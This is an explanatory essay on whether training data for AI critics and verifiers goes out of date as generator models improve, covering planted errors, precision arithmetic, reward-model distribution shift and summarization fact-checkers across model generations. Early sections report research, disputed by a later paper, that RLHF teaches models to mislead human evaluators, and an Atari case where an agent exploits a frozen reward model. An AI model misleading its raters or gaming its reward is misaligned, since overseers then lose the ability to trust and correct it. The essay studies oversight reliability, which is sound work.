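# How language models' mistakes change as the models improve, and whether critic training data goes out of date

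## What critic training data is and what it means for it to age

A critic is a language model trained to point out errors in the output of another model, the generator. It reads a question and the generator's answer, then writes comments such as "this loop skips the last item" or "this date contradicts the source text." *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes early critics built at OpenAI for summaries of stories and articles. Two years later, the company trained CriticGPT, which comments on code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reviewer that checks every code change OpenAI's staff submit.

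To train a critic, developers need faulty outputs and a way to tell good criticism from bad. The faulty outputs come from a particular generator, but developers keep replacing their generators with better ones. If the newer generators make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones, a dataset built from older generators may no longer resemble the outputs that the critic has to check.

Much of the evidence on this comes from two simpler kinds of checker: verifiers, which accept or reject a single answer, and judges, which pick the better of two answers. Both are much easier to study than critics because researchers can score them against an answer key. To score a critic, researchers have to decide whether each written comment is true and whether it matters. A critic's job is also different, because it has to give good reasons, while a verifier can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason and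 still get full marks.

### Why raters need help

Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a generator's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the generator to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The generator can therefore earn a high score for an answer containing an error that the raters overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses.

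Human raters miss many of a model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues showed evaluators a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. Before any RLHF, the evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers in one comparison and 46.7% in another, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's main claim is that RLHF raised these figures to 65.1% and 70.2%, but this is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the training setup. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original conclusion, though they call their own empirical evidence partial. The disputed training affects the pre-RLHF figures only through the choice of questions, because the paper counts only those that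 both versions of the model got wrong.

Labelers miss many flaws even without a time limit. Saunders and colleagues had labelers write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, then gave other labelers unlimited time to find as many faults as they could. The second group found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see a critic's comments. In a more recent test, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and disputed 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also seldom acted on what they noticed, revising their own rating in 21% of cases where the AI rating was wrong and in 17% where it was right.

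So there is good reason to expect trouble if a generator's errors get smaller or harder to see, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this was happening. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, the June 27 post that introduced CriticGPT, the company wrote that as its models advance, ChatGPT "becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle". It added that this makes the raters' comparisons much harder, and called the difficulty a fundamental limitation of RLHF. The post gives no figures for the trend, and although OpenAI has close contact with the rating work, this is a developer's account of its own product and still needs testing.

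### Why developers plant errors

A natural error is one that a generator makes unprompted in ordinary work. A planted error is one that a person, a rule or a model deliberately inserts into an output. Suppose that a user asks for a function that returns the *n* largest numbers in a list and leaves the list itself unchanged. In this invented example, the first version is correct, the second contains a planted bug and the third a natural one:

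```python
# Correct
def largest(numbers, n):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:n]

# Planted bug: a person changed n to n-1
def largest(numbers, n):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)[:n-1]

# Natural bug: the generator wrote this unprompted
def largest(numbers, n):
    numbers.sort(reverse=True)
    return numbers[:n]
```

The second version returns two numbers when asked for the three largest, so almost any test would expose it. The third returns the right numbers but also reorders the user's list, which the request ruled out. A test that checks only the returned numbers will miss this bug. The two terms refer only to where an error came from, since people can also plant subtle bugs and generators still make crude ones.

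The person who plants a bug in an answer knows where it is and what is wrong with it, so they can grade a critique by whether it names that bug. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the CriticGPT paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe three problems with having raters compare critiques of unmodified answers: style influences raters' preferences, obscure claims are hard to confirm, and raters struggle to notice when a critique leaves out an important problem. A known bug eases all three, and McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug.

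Their remaining reason is that many ordinary answers contain no severe problem, which makes them less useful for training a critic. If one answer in twenty contains a severe error, a developer who wants a thousand faulty answers needs people to review roughly 20,000. The contractors in the CriticGPT project took a median of about fifty minutes to review one answer, so the search would take nearly 17,000 hours, and the reviewers would still miss some errors. If a better generator makes a severe error in only one answer in a hundred, the search takes five times as long. Planting a thousand errors takes a thousand edits in either case. Planting therefore saves more money as the generator improves, but people may also find a better generator's real mistakes harder to imitate.

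Planted errors can also be used to measure what a checker misses. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that looks for mistakes in published research papers. Researchers reviewed the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Nobody had a full list of the mistakes in those papers, so the researchers could not count the ones the system missed. To estimate its detection rate (the share of errors that a checker finds), they inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the system found 60% of them.

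How well the 60% figure holds for scientists' real mistakes depends on how closely the inserted errors resemble them, and the person who plants the errors chooses the mix. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. More omissions would probably have lowered every score. Litvak says nobody knows how this mix compares with the errors in real papers.

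### The two parts of a planted-error dataset

A planted-error dataset has two parts that can go out of date independently. One is the host output, the text or code into which someone inserts the error. An older model wrote it, in its own style and at the length users asked for at the time. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and OpenAI listed this as a limitation of the method. By late 2025 Trębacz and colleagues were giving their reviewer access to a whole code repository, because a reviewer that sees only the changed lines often misses how a change affects the rest of the program. A critic trained only on short, self-contained answers may do badly on repository code even when the bugs are of a familiar kind.

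The other part is the inserted errors. People choose them, or write rules to produce them, with the mistakes of current models in mind. Some of the mismatch is there from the start. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors that language models make naturally. Such a gap is a defect in the dataset, but the data ages only if the gap widens as generators change.

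Replacing old host code costs less than replacing an old list of bug types. A developer can take a list drawn up in 2023 and insert those bugs into code that a current model wrote, and the new code costs little more than the computing time to generate it. Drawing up a new list takes people who have studied what the current model gets wrong. In datasets of natural errors, the errors are harder to separate from the text around them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, both from the same generator. When they moved to newer generators, the style of the answers and the errors in them changed together, so a benefit from the newer data can't be attributed to either change alone.

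### When a loss counts as aging

A generator's error profile is how often it errs, which types of error it makes and how hard each is to detect. A change in this profile can make checkers do worse even if no training data has gone out of date.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 general-purpose language models, with no special training as verifiers, to check answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the models generating the answers got stronger, the verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers. The verifiers had no training set of old errors that could have gone out of date, though their general training may have included older models' text. The likelier explanation is that stronger models' errors are harder to detect.

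The early OpenAI work on summaries supports the same conclusion. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers had no flaw that labelers could find, compared with over 30% of the strongest models' answers. Even when labelers could find a flaw, critics were less likely to produce a helpful critique if the answer came from a larger model. Saunders and colleagues note that the critics' training data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs than of smaller models' outputs. If a mismatch with the training data had been the cause, the larger models' answers should have been easier to critique.

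Aging is the part of a checker's loss in performance on newer outputs that training on newer outputs would recover. In an invented example, a critic trained on 2024 outputs catches 80% of the errors in 2024 outputs and 60% of those in 2026 outputs, a loss of 20 points. The developer trains a second critic from the same starting model, by the same method and with the same amount of data, but on 2026 outputs. It catches 65% of the errors in 2026 outputs, so five points of the loss are due to aging. The other 15 reflect errors that are harder for a critic of this strength. New data of the same kind won't recover those points, though a stronger critic might. The comparison also has to hold the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that a checker wrongly flags) steady, since a critic can catch more errors by flagging more outputs. Singh and colleagues measured the equivalent quantity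 for judges and named it the refresh advantage, meaning the gain on new outputs from training on new outputs instead of old ones.

Most observations from real use can't be split up in this way. Trębacz and colleagues tested their code reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, and it recovered fewer of them in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, than in code written by people. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Codex's errors may be harder to see, or the reviewer's training may have prepared it better for human code. The test set may also contribute to the gap, since it holds only issues that people had found. Without results from a second reviewer trained on a different mix of code, we can't tell these explanations apart.

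Three questions need separate answers. The first is whether the error profile changes from one model generation to the next, where a generation means models of roughly the same release period and strength. Answering this requires counting and classifying the errors that successive generators make. The second is whether the change hurts a trained critic, which researchers have to test by holding the critic fixed and varying the generator. The third is whether fresh data restores the critic's performance, which requires training the critic twice, once on old outputs and once on new ones. If the error profile changes and hurts the critic, but fresh data doesn't help, a developer would do better to spend money on a stronger critic than on a new set of errors.

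## How a change in a generator's mistakes lowers a critic's accuracy

A critic's detection rate is a weighted average over the types of error in the outputs it checks. Write *p* for a type's share of all the wrong outputs and *d* for the critic's detection rate on that type. If each wrong output contains one error, then:

detection rate = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + *p*₃*d*₃ + …

The share of mistakes a critic catches can fall when the generator's mix of mistakes changes, even if the critic is as good at each type as before. In an invented example, a critic catches 95% of surface errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, and 40% of deep errors, such as a neat solution to the wrong problem. An older generator's mistakes are 70% surface and 30% deep, so the critic catches 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5% of them. A newer generator's mistakes are 20% surface and 80% deep, so the same critic catches 0.20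 × 95% + 0.80 × 40% = 51%.

With two types of error, the loss equals the shift in shares multiplied by the gap between the two detection rates, here 0.50 × 55 points = 27.5 points. A critic that caught 80% of deep errors would lose only 7.5 points from the same shift.

Detection rates can differ greatly between types of mistake. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) built a statistical detector that looks for signs of error in a model's worked solutions to school math problems, such as false equations or unused numbers. It flagged about half of all the wrong solutions, but only 12% of those in which the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan. In one such solution, the model multiplied the 16 eggs that some ducks lay each day by the 3 eaten at breakfast, and every equation it wrote was true. The detector flagged correct solutions more often than it flagged these wrong plans, at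 18.3%. Hegde used one weak model from 2023, and a critic that understands the question might notice the wrong plan.

### Five changes in a generator's outputs

A new generator can affect a critic's results in five ways, and several may happen at once:

- Errors become rarer. The detection rate need not move, but a smaller share of the critic's flags will be right.
- The mix of error types shifts, as in the example above. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this: they found fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, in the answers of stronger generators.
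- Errors within a type become subtler. If the critic's detection rate on deep errors dropped from 40% to 25%, it would catch 39% of the newer generator's mistakes instead of 51%.
- New types of error appear. If a tenth of the newer generator's mistakes were of a type that the critic never catches, and the rest kept the same mix, the detection rate would fall from 51% to 46%.
- Correct outputs change in style or length. This leaves the detection rate alone but can raise or lower the false-alarm rate.

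Whether a change counts as a shift in the mix of mistakes or as mistakes becoming subtler depends on how finely researchers divide the types. A researcher who splits deep errors into "misread the question" and "overlooked a special case" may record a shift in the mix, while one who groups them together sees a single type getting harder. The critic's total loss of accuracy is the same either way, but the finer division can show that the old dataset already contains some examples of the harder kind, which a developer could use more heavily in training.

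A change in a generator's correct outputs can lower a critic's accuracy even if its errors stay the same, though this gets less attention than changes in errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier mistakes, describes an audit of about 226,000 answers rejected by programs that apply fixed rules. The audit found that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and that they had most often been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A language model should handle unfamiliar notation better than these programs, but a critic can learn false cues of its own. If most of the long answers in its training data contained an error, it may treat length as a sign of error and flag more correct answers as wrong when a newer generator writes longer answers.

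### Why rarer errors make flags less reliable

The share of flags that are right, which researchers call precision, depends on how often the generator errs as well as on how good the critic is:

precision = (error rate × detection rate) ÷ (error rate × detection rate + share of correct outputs × false-alarm rate)

This is Bayes' rule, as *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes. Suppose that the critic in the invented example wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. The older generator gets 30% of its outputs wrong and the newer one 5%. For 20,000 outputs from each, the results are as follows, with a middle column in which errors become rarer but the mix of types stays the same:

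| | Older generator | Newer generator, old mix | Newer generator, new mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface errors | 4,200 | 700 | 200 |
| Deep errors | 1,800 | 300 | 800 |
| Errors caught | 4,710 | 785 | 510 |
| Errors missed | 1,290 | 215 | 490 |
| False alarms | 1,400 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Precision | 77% | 29% | 21% |

The critic's precision falls from 77% to 21%. It would fall to 29% even if the only change were that errors became rarer, so most of the drop happens because errors are rarer, not because the critic detects fewer of them. Even a critic that caught every error would have a precision of only 34% on the newer generator if its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%.

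The outputs have become more reliable. An output that passes the critic without a flag is wrong 9% of the time with the older generator and 3% of the time with the newer one. Deep errors fell from 1,800 to 800, and they make up most of the new mix only because surface errors fell much faster. The critic's detection rate can therefore fall without users seeing more mistakes, though the critic removes a smaller share of the mistakes that remain and its false alarms take up more of the reviewers' time.

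A developer could easily miss the weaker detection. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that engineers track rejection rates, among other signals, to spot a mismatch between a reward model and new outputs. In the invented example, the critic flags 31% of the older generator's outputs and 12% of the newer one's. If the newer generator's mistakes had kept the old mix, the critic would have flagged 13%. The flag rate alone would therefore hardly show the developer that the critic had lost a third of its detection rate.

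The precision a critic needs depends on what happens after it flags an answer. Hegde works this out for a system that makes the generator try again whenever a checker flags its answer. A retry repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so retrying helps overall only if precision exceeds the spoil rate divided by the sum of the repair and spoil rates. If retries repaired 60% of the wrong answers and spoiled 20% of the right ones, the threshold would be 25%. The invented critic would exceed it at a precision of 29%, but at 21% retries would spoil more answers than they repaired. Real checkers can have precision this low. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a precision of 28% for one stage of a checker on claims about formation energy, a property of chemical compounds.

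### What new training data can and cannot do about rarity

New training data can lower the critic's false-alarm rate, but it can't change how often the generator makes mistakes. To get back to 77% precision on the newer generator, the hypothetical critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.8%.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separates the effect of a change in the kind of error from the effect of errors being rare. The researchers trained a classifier to spot places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of the training examples were correct code and half contained a randomly planted bug. The classifier was almost perfect on a test set built in the same way. When the researchers replaced the planted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, the detection rate fell by 56% and precision by 7%.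 They then added a large amount of correct code to imitate real software, where bugs are rare, and precision fell to 3%. The study compares planted bugs with human programmers' bugs, so it doesn't measure how fast a language model's errors change.

He and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to give a detector a second round of training on a small number of real bugs and a realistic amount of correct code. For bugs where the programmer had used the wrong operator, such as "less than" for "greater than", precision rose from 10% to 52%, while the detection rate fell from 49% to 44%. Given the size of the test set, these figures imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 5.4% to 0.5%. For wrong variables, precision rose from 3% to 65%, but the detection rate fell from 35% to 14%. The real bugs mattered as well as the correct code. When the second round used planted bugs instead, the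 detector caught only 6% of the wrong operators.

A critic can also lower its false-alarm rate just by flagging less of everything. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that verifiers with an earlier audit and repair in their context became less inclined to flag in all 15 combinations of model and wording tested. None showed a reliable gain in the ability to tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. The bug detectors did get better at telling correct code from buggy code. As He and colleagues raised the share of correct code in the second round from half to a realistic level, average precision, which summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, doubled from 20 to 40 for wrong operators.

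### Reward models off their training distribution

Researchers encountered the same problem earlier with reward models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, notes that a machine learning model's predictions are usually meaningful only on inputs like those it was trained on. As the agent trains, its behavior moves away from the examples the reward model was trained on. The reward model may then underrate unfamiliar good behavior, which the agent won't learn, or overrate bad behavior, which training will reinforce. Leike and colleagues consider this more serious than the same weakness in the agent, because developers can sometimes repair an agent with further training if the reward model still works.

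In an experiment on Atari games, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Over time, the reward model's scores rose while the agent's actual game score fell sharply. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, later studied this kind of failure, in which a reward model that worked for one agent fails when reused to train a new one.

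Reward models are only partly comparable to critics. Training pushes an agent toward whatever its reward model overrates, so the agent's remaining mistakes are concentrated where the reward model is weakest. A critic has this effect on the generator only if its comments influence the ratings used in RLHF.

Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution to this problem. As stopgaps, they suggested handing unfamiliar cases to a person or widening the training data to cover all the relevant cases. They favored collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model is updated as the agent changes. They also wanted people to give feedback on bad outcomes before those outcomes occur, which is similar to planting errors that a generator seldom makes. In their longer-term plan, agents help people evaluate other agents, much as critics do now. They suggested training all these agents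 together so that each learns from the right distribution.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a later, theoretical explanation of how even unlimited old data can mislead a reward model when no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the settings that fit the old outputs best overall, which can leave errors on kinds of output that were rare among them. The settings that best fit the new outputs are generally different, so more old data only brings the model closer to the wrong settings. A reward model that could represent the preferences exactly would not face this trade-off.

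Their remedy keeps the old labels but reweights the examples. Each old example is weighted in proportion to how likely the new generator is to produce it, divided by how likely the old generator was. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this method did significantly better than standard RLHF without any new labels. For the invented critic, it would multiply the weight of each deep error by 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.7, and of each surface error by 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.3. Reweighting old data may therefore reduce the need for new data. The method becomes less reliable as the weights grow, because a few old examples then determine most of the result.

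Reweighting the old data can't help with an error type that never appears in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves a general version of this. If some kinds of input occur in use but never in training, two labeling rules can agree on all the training data and still give opposite labels to the new inputs. No learner that sees only the training data can guarantee a low error under both rules. The proof assumes that nothing else constrains the labels, but a critic built on a language model starts with much relevant knowledge. For example, its pretraining data may have included textbook explanations of timing bugs, even if no one planted a timing bug in its critic training data. The critic may therefore still catch new types of error, though this isn't guaranteed.

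Zhao also gives a standard upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. The limit is the sum of three terms: the classifier's error on the old data, a measure of how different the old and new inputs look to classifiers of that kind, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier of that kind could achieve on both. If the new errors are too hard for every classifier of that kind, the third term is large, and better-matched training data won't reduce it. The second and third terms correspond to the distinction between aging and errors that are harder for a critic of a given strength.

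Good results on a test set drawn from old outputs give limited reassurance. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its own data distribution and still produce an agent that does far worse than it could have, mainly because the distribution shifts during training. A sufficiently low test error does rule this out, but a summary of the paper on LessWrong adds that, for many methods, large classes of realistic data distributions offer no such guarantee in the worst case. It also says that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody has determined how far these failures explain the problems seen in RLHF.

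Using several critics doesn't help with an error that all of them miss. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* includes this shared blind spot in its calculation. If 5% of a generator's outputs are wrong and a fifth of those errors lie in the blind spot, at least 1% of the outputs will stay wrong however many critics with that blind spot check them. Critics trained on one old list of planted errors could well share a blind spot.

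### When the argument fails

The calculation depends on the critic detecting some types of error more often than others. If a critic has learned a general skill, such as working through a solution and checking each claim, and this skill finds every type equally often, the mix of errors makes no difference. For example, a critic that detects 70% of surface errors and 70% of deep errors catches 70% of any mixture of the two. But a critic with a general skill may still find subtle errors harder to detect than obvious ones. Its detection rate would then fall as subtle errors became more common, even if its training data had not gone out of date.

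The argument that old data goes out of date is also weaker if the planted set already over-represents hard errors. Suppose that developers made 90% of their planted errors deep, and that training on these raised the critic's detection rate on deep errors from 40% to 80%. If it still caught 95% of surface errors, it would catch 81.5% of the errors in the planted set, 90.5% of the older generator's and 83% of the newer generator's. Its detection rate would still be lower on the newer generator's errors than on the older one's, but by 7.5 points instead of 27.5, and the newer outputs would resemble the training data more closely than the older ones did. A developer could then keep using the dataset until generators started making errors that it doesn't cover. The opposite case is a critic that overlooks types of error that were rare in its training data, as CriticGPT did.

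These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What is true of the critic | Detection rate on newer outputs | Gain from training on newer outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has learned mainly the old error types | Falls, most of all on types rare or absent in the old data | Large |
| Its skill is general, but the newer errors are harder | Falls, whichever outputs it trained on | Small |
| Its skill is general and equal across all types | Stays the same | None |
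| Its planted errors already over-represent the hard types | Falls only a little, and is at least as high as on the planted set | Small |

In all four cases, precision falls as errors become rarer, unless the false-alarm rate falls too. So a drop in precision can't show which case applies.

Some evidence suggests that a checker can stay reliable as the outputs it checks change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small language model using a judge's estimated probability that an answer is right as the reward. The researchers had already calibrated the judge on other answers. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's average score stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, so it showed no sign of starting to overrate the new answers. But one small model changes far less in 100 steps than a company's models do from one generation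 to the next. An average over all answers can also stay accurate while the judge gets worse at a rare type of error, because rare errors have little effect on the average.

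## Error detectors across successive generations of summarization systems

News summarization has an unusually long record of error detectors being used on successive generations of summarization systems. Researchers label the factual errors in machine-written summaries, meaning claims that the source article contradicts or doesn't support. They also build detectors that look for these errors by comparing a summary with its article.

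*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine of these labeled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. The oldest systems predate the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early Transformer systems such as BERTSum and GPT-2. The newest group consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were trained first on large amounts of general text and then on summaries. Most of the systems appeared between 2017 and 2020, so the benchmark covers about three years of progress, all before ChatGPT.

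The study tested five purpose-built detectors. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv use a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and DAE checks the grammatical links between words. A 2023 revision of the paper added four ways of prompting ChatGPT to judge a summary.

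Tang and colleagues scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct summaries it accepts and the share of wrong summaries it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and balanced accuracy doesn't fall just because errors become rarer. Most of the detectors output a number, and a summary counts as wrong if its number is below a threshold. The researchers chose this threshold separately for each detector, dataset and group, using labeled summaries that they kept out of the test. So if a detector gives all newer summaries slightly higher numbers, its threshold rises too, and its balanced accuracy doesn't fall.

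### Accuracy by generation

The articles come from two sources. CNN/DailyMail summaries run to several sentences and stay close to the article's wording. XSum summaries condense a BBC article into one sentence and rephrase much more. Balanced accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Detector | CNN/DailyMail: oldest | Middle | Newest | XSum: oldest | Middle | Newest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
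| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
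| ChatGPT, score out of 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

DAE has no scores for the older XSum systems because its training data included their summaries.

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors did worse on the newest systems than on the oldest. The purpose-built detectors lost an average of 10 points and the ChatGPT prompts lost 16. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the errors, from obvious ones such as repetition in the oldest systems to more nuanced ones in the newer systems.

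QAFactEval beat QuestEval by 15 points on the oldest summaries but trailed it by two on the newest. The oldest systems wrote about 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so a detector's score on all the summaries pooled together depends mostly on how well it catches outdated errors. Tang and colleagues conclude that much of the recent improvement in detection came on summaries from these older systems.

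The three groups differ in labeling as well as age, because different teams labeled different parts of them. One of the nine datasets, FRANK, covers all three groups with a single labeling method. Within FRANK, the purpose-built detectors scored an average of 10.5 points lower on the newest systems than on the oldest, so the overall drop doesn't depend on comparing different teams' labels.

The figures for individual detectors are much less certain. Tang and colleagues also tried a single threshold per detector for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, instead of one for each dataset. QAFactEval rose from 61.6% to 67.8% and QuestEval from 63.7% to 70.2%, while SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%. The average for the five purpose-built detectors rose only from 63.7% to 65.7%.

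The detectors show no general decline on XSum. Of the eight with scores for every group, six did better on the newest systems than on the oldest. But the detectors were already weak on the oldest XSum summaries, so their scores had less room to fall. The labels are also harder to compare, because all the summaries from the two older groups came from one dataset and all the newest ones came from four others.

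### Whether the types of error changed

Four of the datasets record what kind of error each summary contains. Tang and colleagues sorted these errors into intrinsic ones, which misstate something in the article, and extrinsic ones, which add something that isn't in it. On CNN/DailyMail, about half of the errors were extrinsic, and that share fell slightly from the oldest systems to the newer ones. On XSum, the extrinsic share stayed at about 70%.

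This change in the mix of error types is too small to explain the loss of accuracy on CNN/DailyMail. QAFactEval caught about 73% of the summaries with only extrinsic errors and 55% of those with only intrinsic ones. Given that 18-point gap, even a ten-point shift toward intrinsic errors would lower its detection rate by less than two points. So the errors within each type probably became subtler, unless finer categories would reveal a larger shift.

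Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, describe a subtle error from one of the newest systems. The summary attributed a plan to "West Sussex's police and crime commissioner". The article mentioned West Sussex County Council, but the commissioner it quoted was responsible for Sussex. To catch this, a detector has to connect the commissioner's name with several later mentions of her, and Chan and colleagues' own detector missed it.

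The labels aren't consistent enough to measure small changes in error types. Two teams labeled the same XSum summaries and reported very different mixes of errors. Other teams disagreed about BART, with one finding more intrinsic errors and another finding more extrinsic errors involving nouns. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries that one dataset labeled correct and another labeled wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) cites evidence that human relabeling can substantially change the results of such evaluations.

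### Detectors trained on errors made by rule

There was no large set of labeled summary errors to train a detector on, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, made one automatically by planting errors. They studied summaries from systems of the time and found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns. They then took sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles and swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". For correct examples, they used original sentences and paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back.

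Researchers trained the error detector FactCC on about a million examples generated by rule, half of them wrong. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on real summaries from ten systems. The same model reached only 52% when trained on existing datasets for logical inference or fact-checking. FactCC's failures mostly involved commonsense errors, which people spot easily but are hard to generate by rule.

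Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared these rule-made errors with real ones. Their detectors, trained on the rule-made data, scored over 90% on new examples made by the same rules, but about 75% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries and between 51% and 54% on XSum. They built a second training set from a paraphrasing model's tenth-best outputs, but detectors trained on these model-made errors did no better, also scoring close to chance on XSum.

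FactCC probably failed on XSum because its rules didn't cover the main type of error. In BART's XSum summaries, 60% of the errors added information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's rules took each replacement name from the same article, so its name swaps couldn't imitate an invented name.

Training on real errors worked much better, but only on the same kind of summary. Goyal and Durrett's detector, trained on 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries, scored 79% on XSum and only 56% on CNN/DailyMail. These mismatches existed while the summarization systems were still current, so they are not a sign that the training data had aged. A developer who finds that an old set of planted errors works badly on a new generator should check whether it ever worked well on real errors.

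### Harder errors or outdated training data

Tang and colleagues didn't retrain the detectors for each generation, so their figures can't separate harder errors from aging.

The ChatGPT results suggest that harder errors are at least part of the cause. Those detectors were prompts and used no training set of older summary errors, yet their performance fell more on CNN/DailyMail than that of the purpose-built detectors. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results with general-purpose verifiers.

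The two SummaC detectors offer a more direct comparison, because SummaC-Conv has a layer trained on FactCC's planted errors and SummaC-ZS doesn't. If outdated planted errors were the main cause of the decline, SummaC-Conv should lose more. With a threshold for each dataset, SummaC-Conv lost 9 points on CNN/DailyMail and SummaC-ZS lost 13. With a single threshold for the newest group, SummaC-Conv lost 18 and SummaC-ZS lost 12, so which detector lost more depends on how the researchers set the threshold.

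A small experiment by Goyal and Durrett comes closer to a retraining test. For each of four XSum systems, two from before the Transformer and two early Transformers, they trained one detector on 2,000 labeled summaries by other systems and a second on the same data plus 200 summaries by the tested system. In three of the four cases, the detector trained without the extra summaries did slightly better.

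Errors from one system can therefore train a detector for another, even one with a different architecture. But all four systems learned from the same XSum data, in which about three-quarters of the human-written summaries contain claims that the article doesn't support. The systems may have made similar errors because they learned them from those summaries. That would also explain why the share of extrinsic errors on XSum stayed at 70% as the systems improved.

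Chan and colleagues trained their detector on summaries from every group in AggreFact and had it name the types of error. Its balanced accuracy was almost the same on the newest systems (64.1%) as on the oldest (65.5%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 48.6% on the oldest systems and 35.1% on the newest. Much of that difference may be because the newest systems make fewer errors, which lowers precision. Including newer errors in the training data may have kept balanced accuracy level, but Chan and colleagues didn't train a version without them.

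### Summaries by large language models

The systems in AggreFact learned to summarize from example summaries. Large language models can summarize from an instruction alone, and they make different errors. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), two linguists marked unsupported claims in summaries that GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, wrote of everyday conversations. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such claim, a smaller share than for the older systems.

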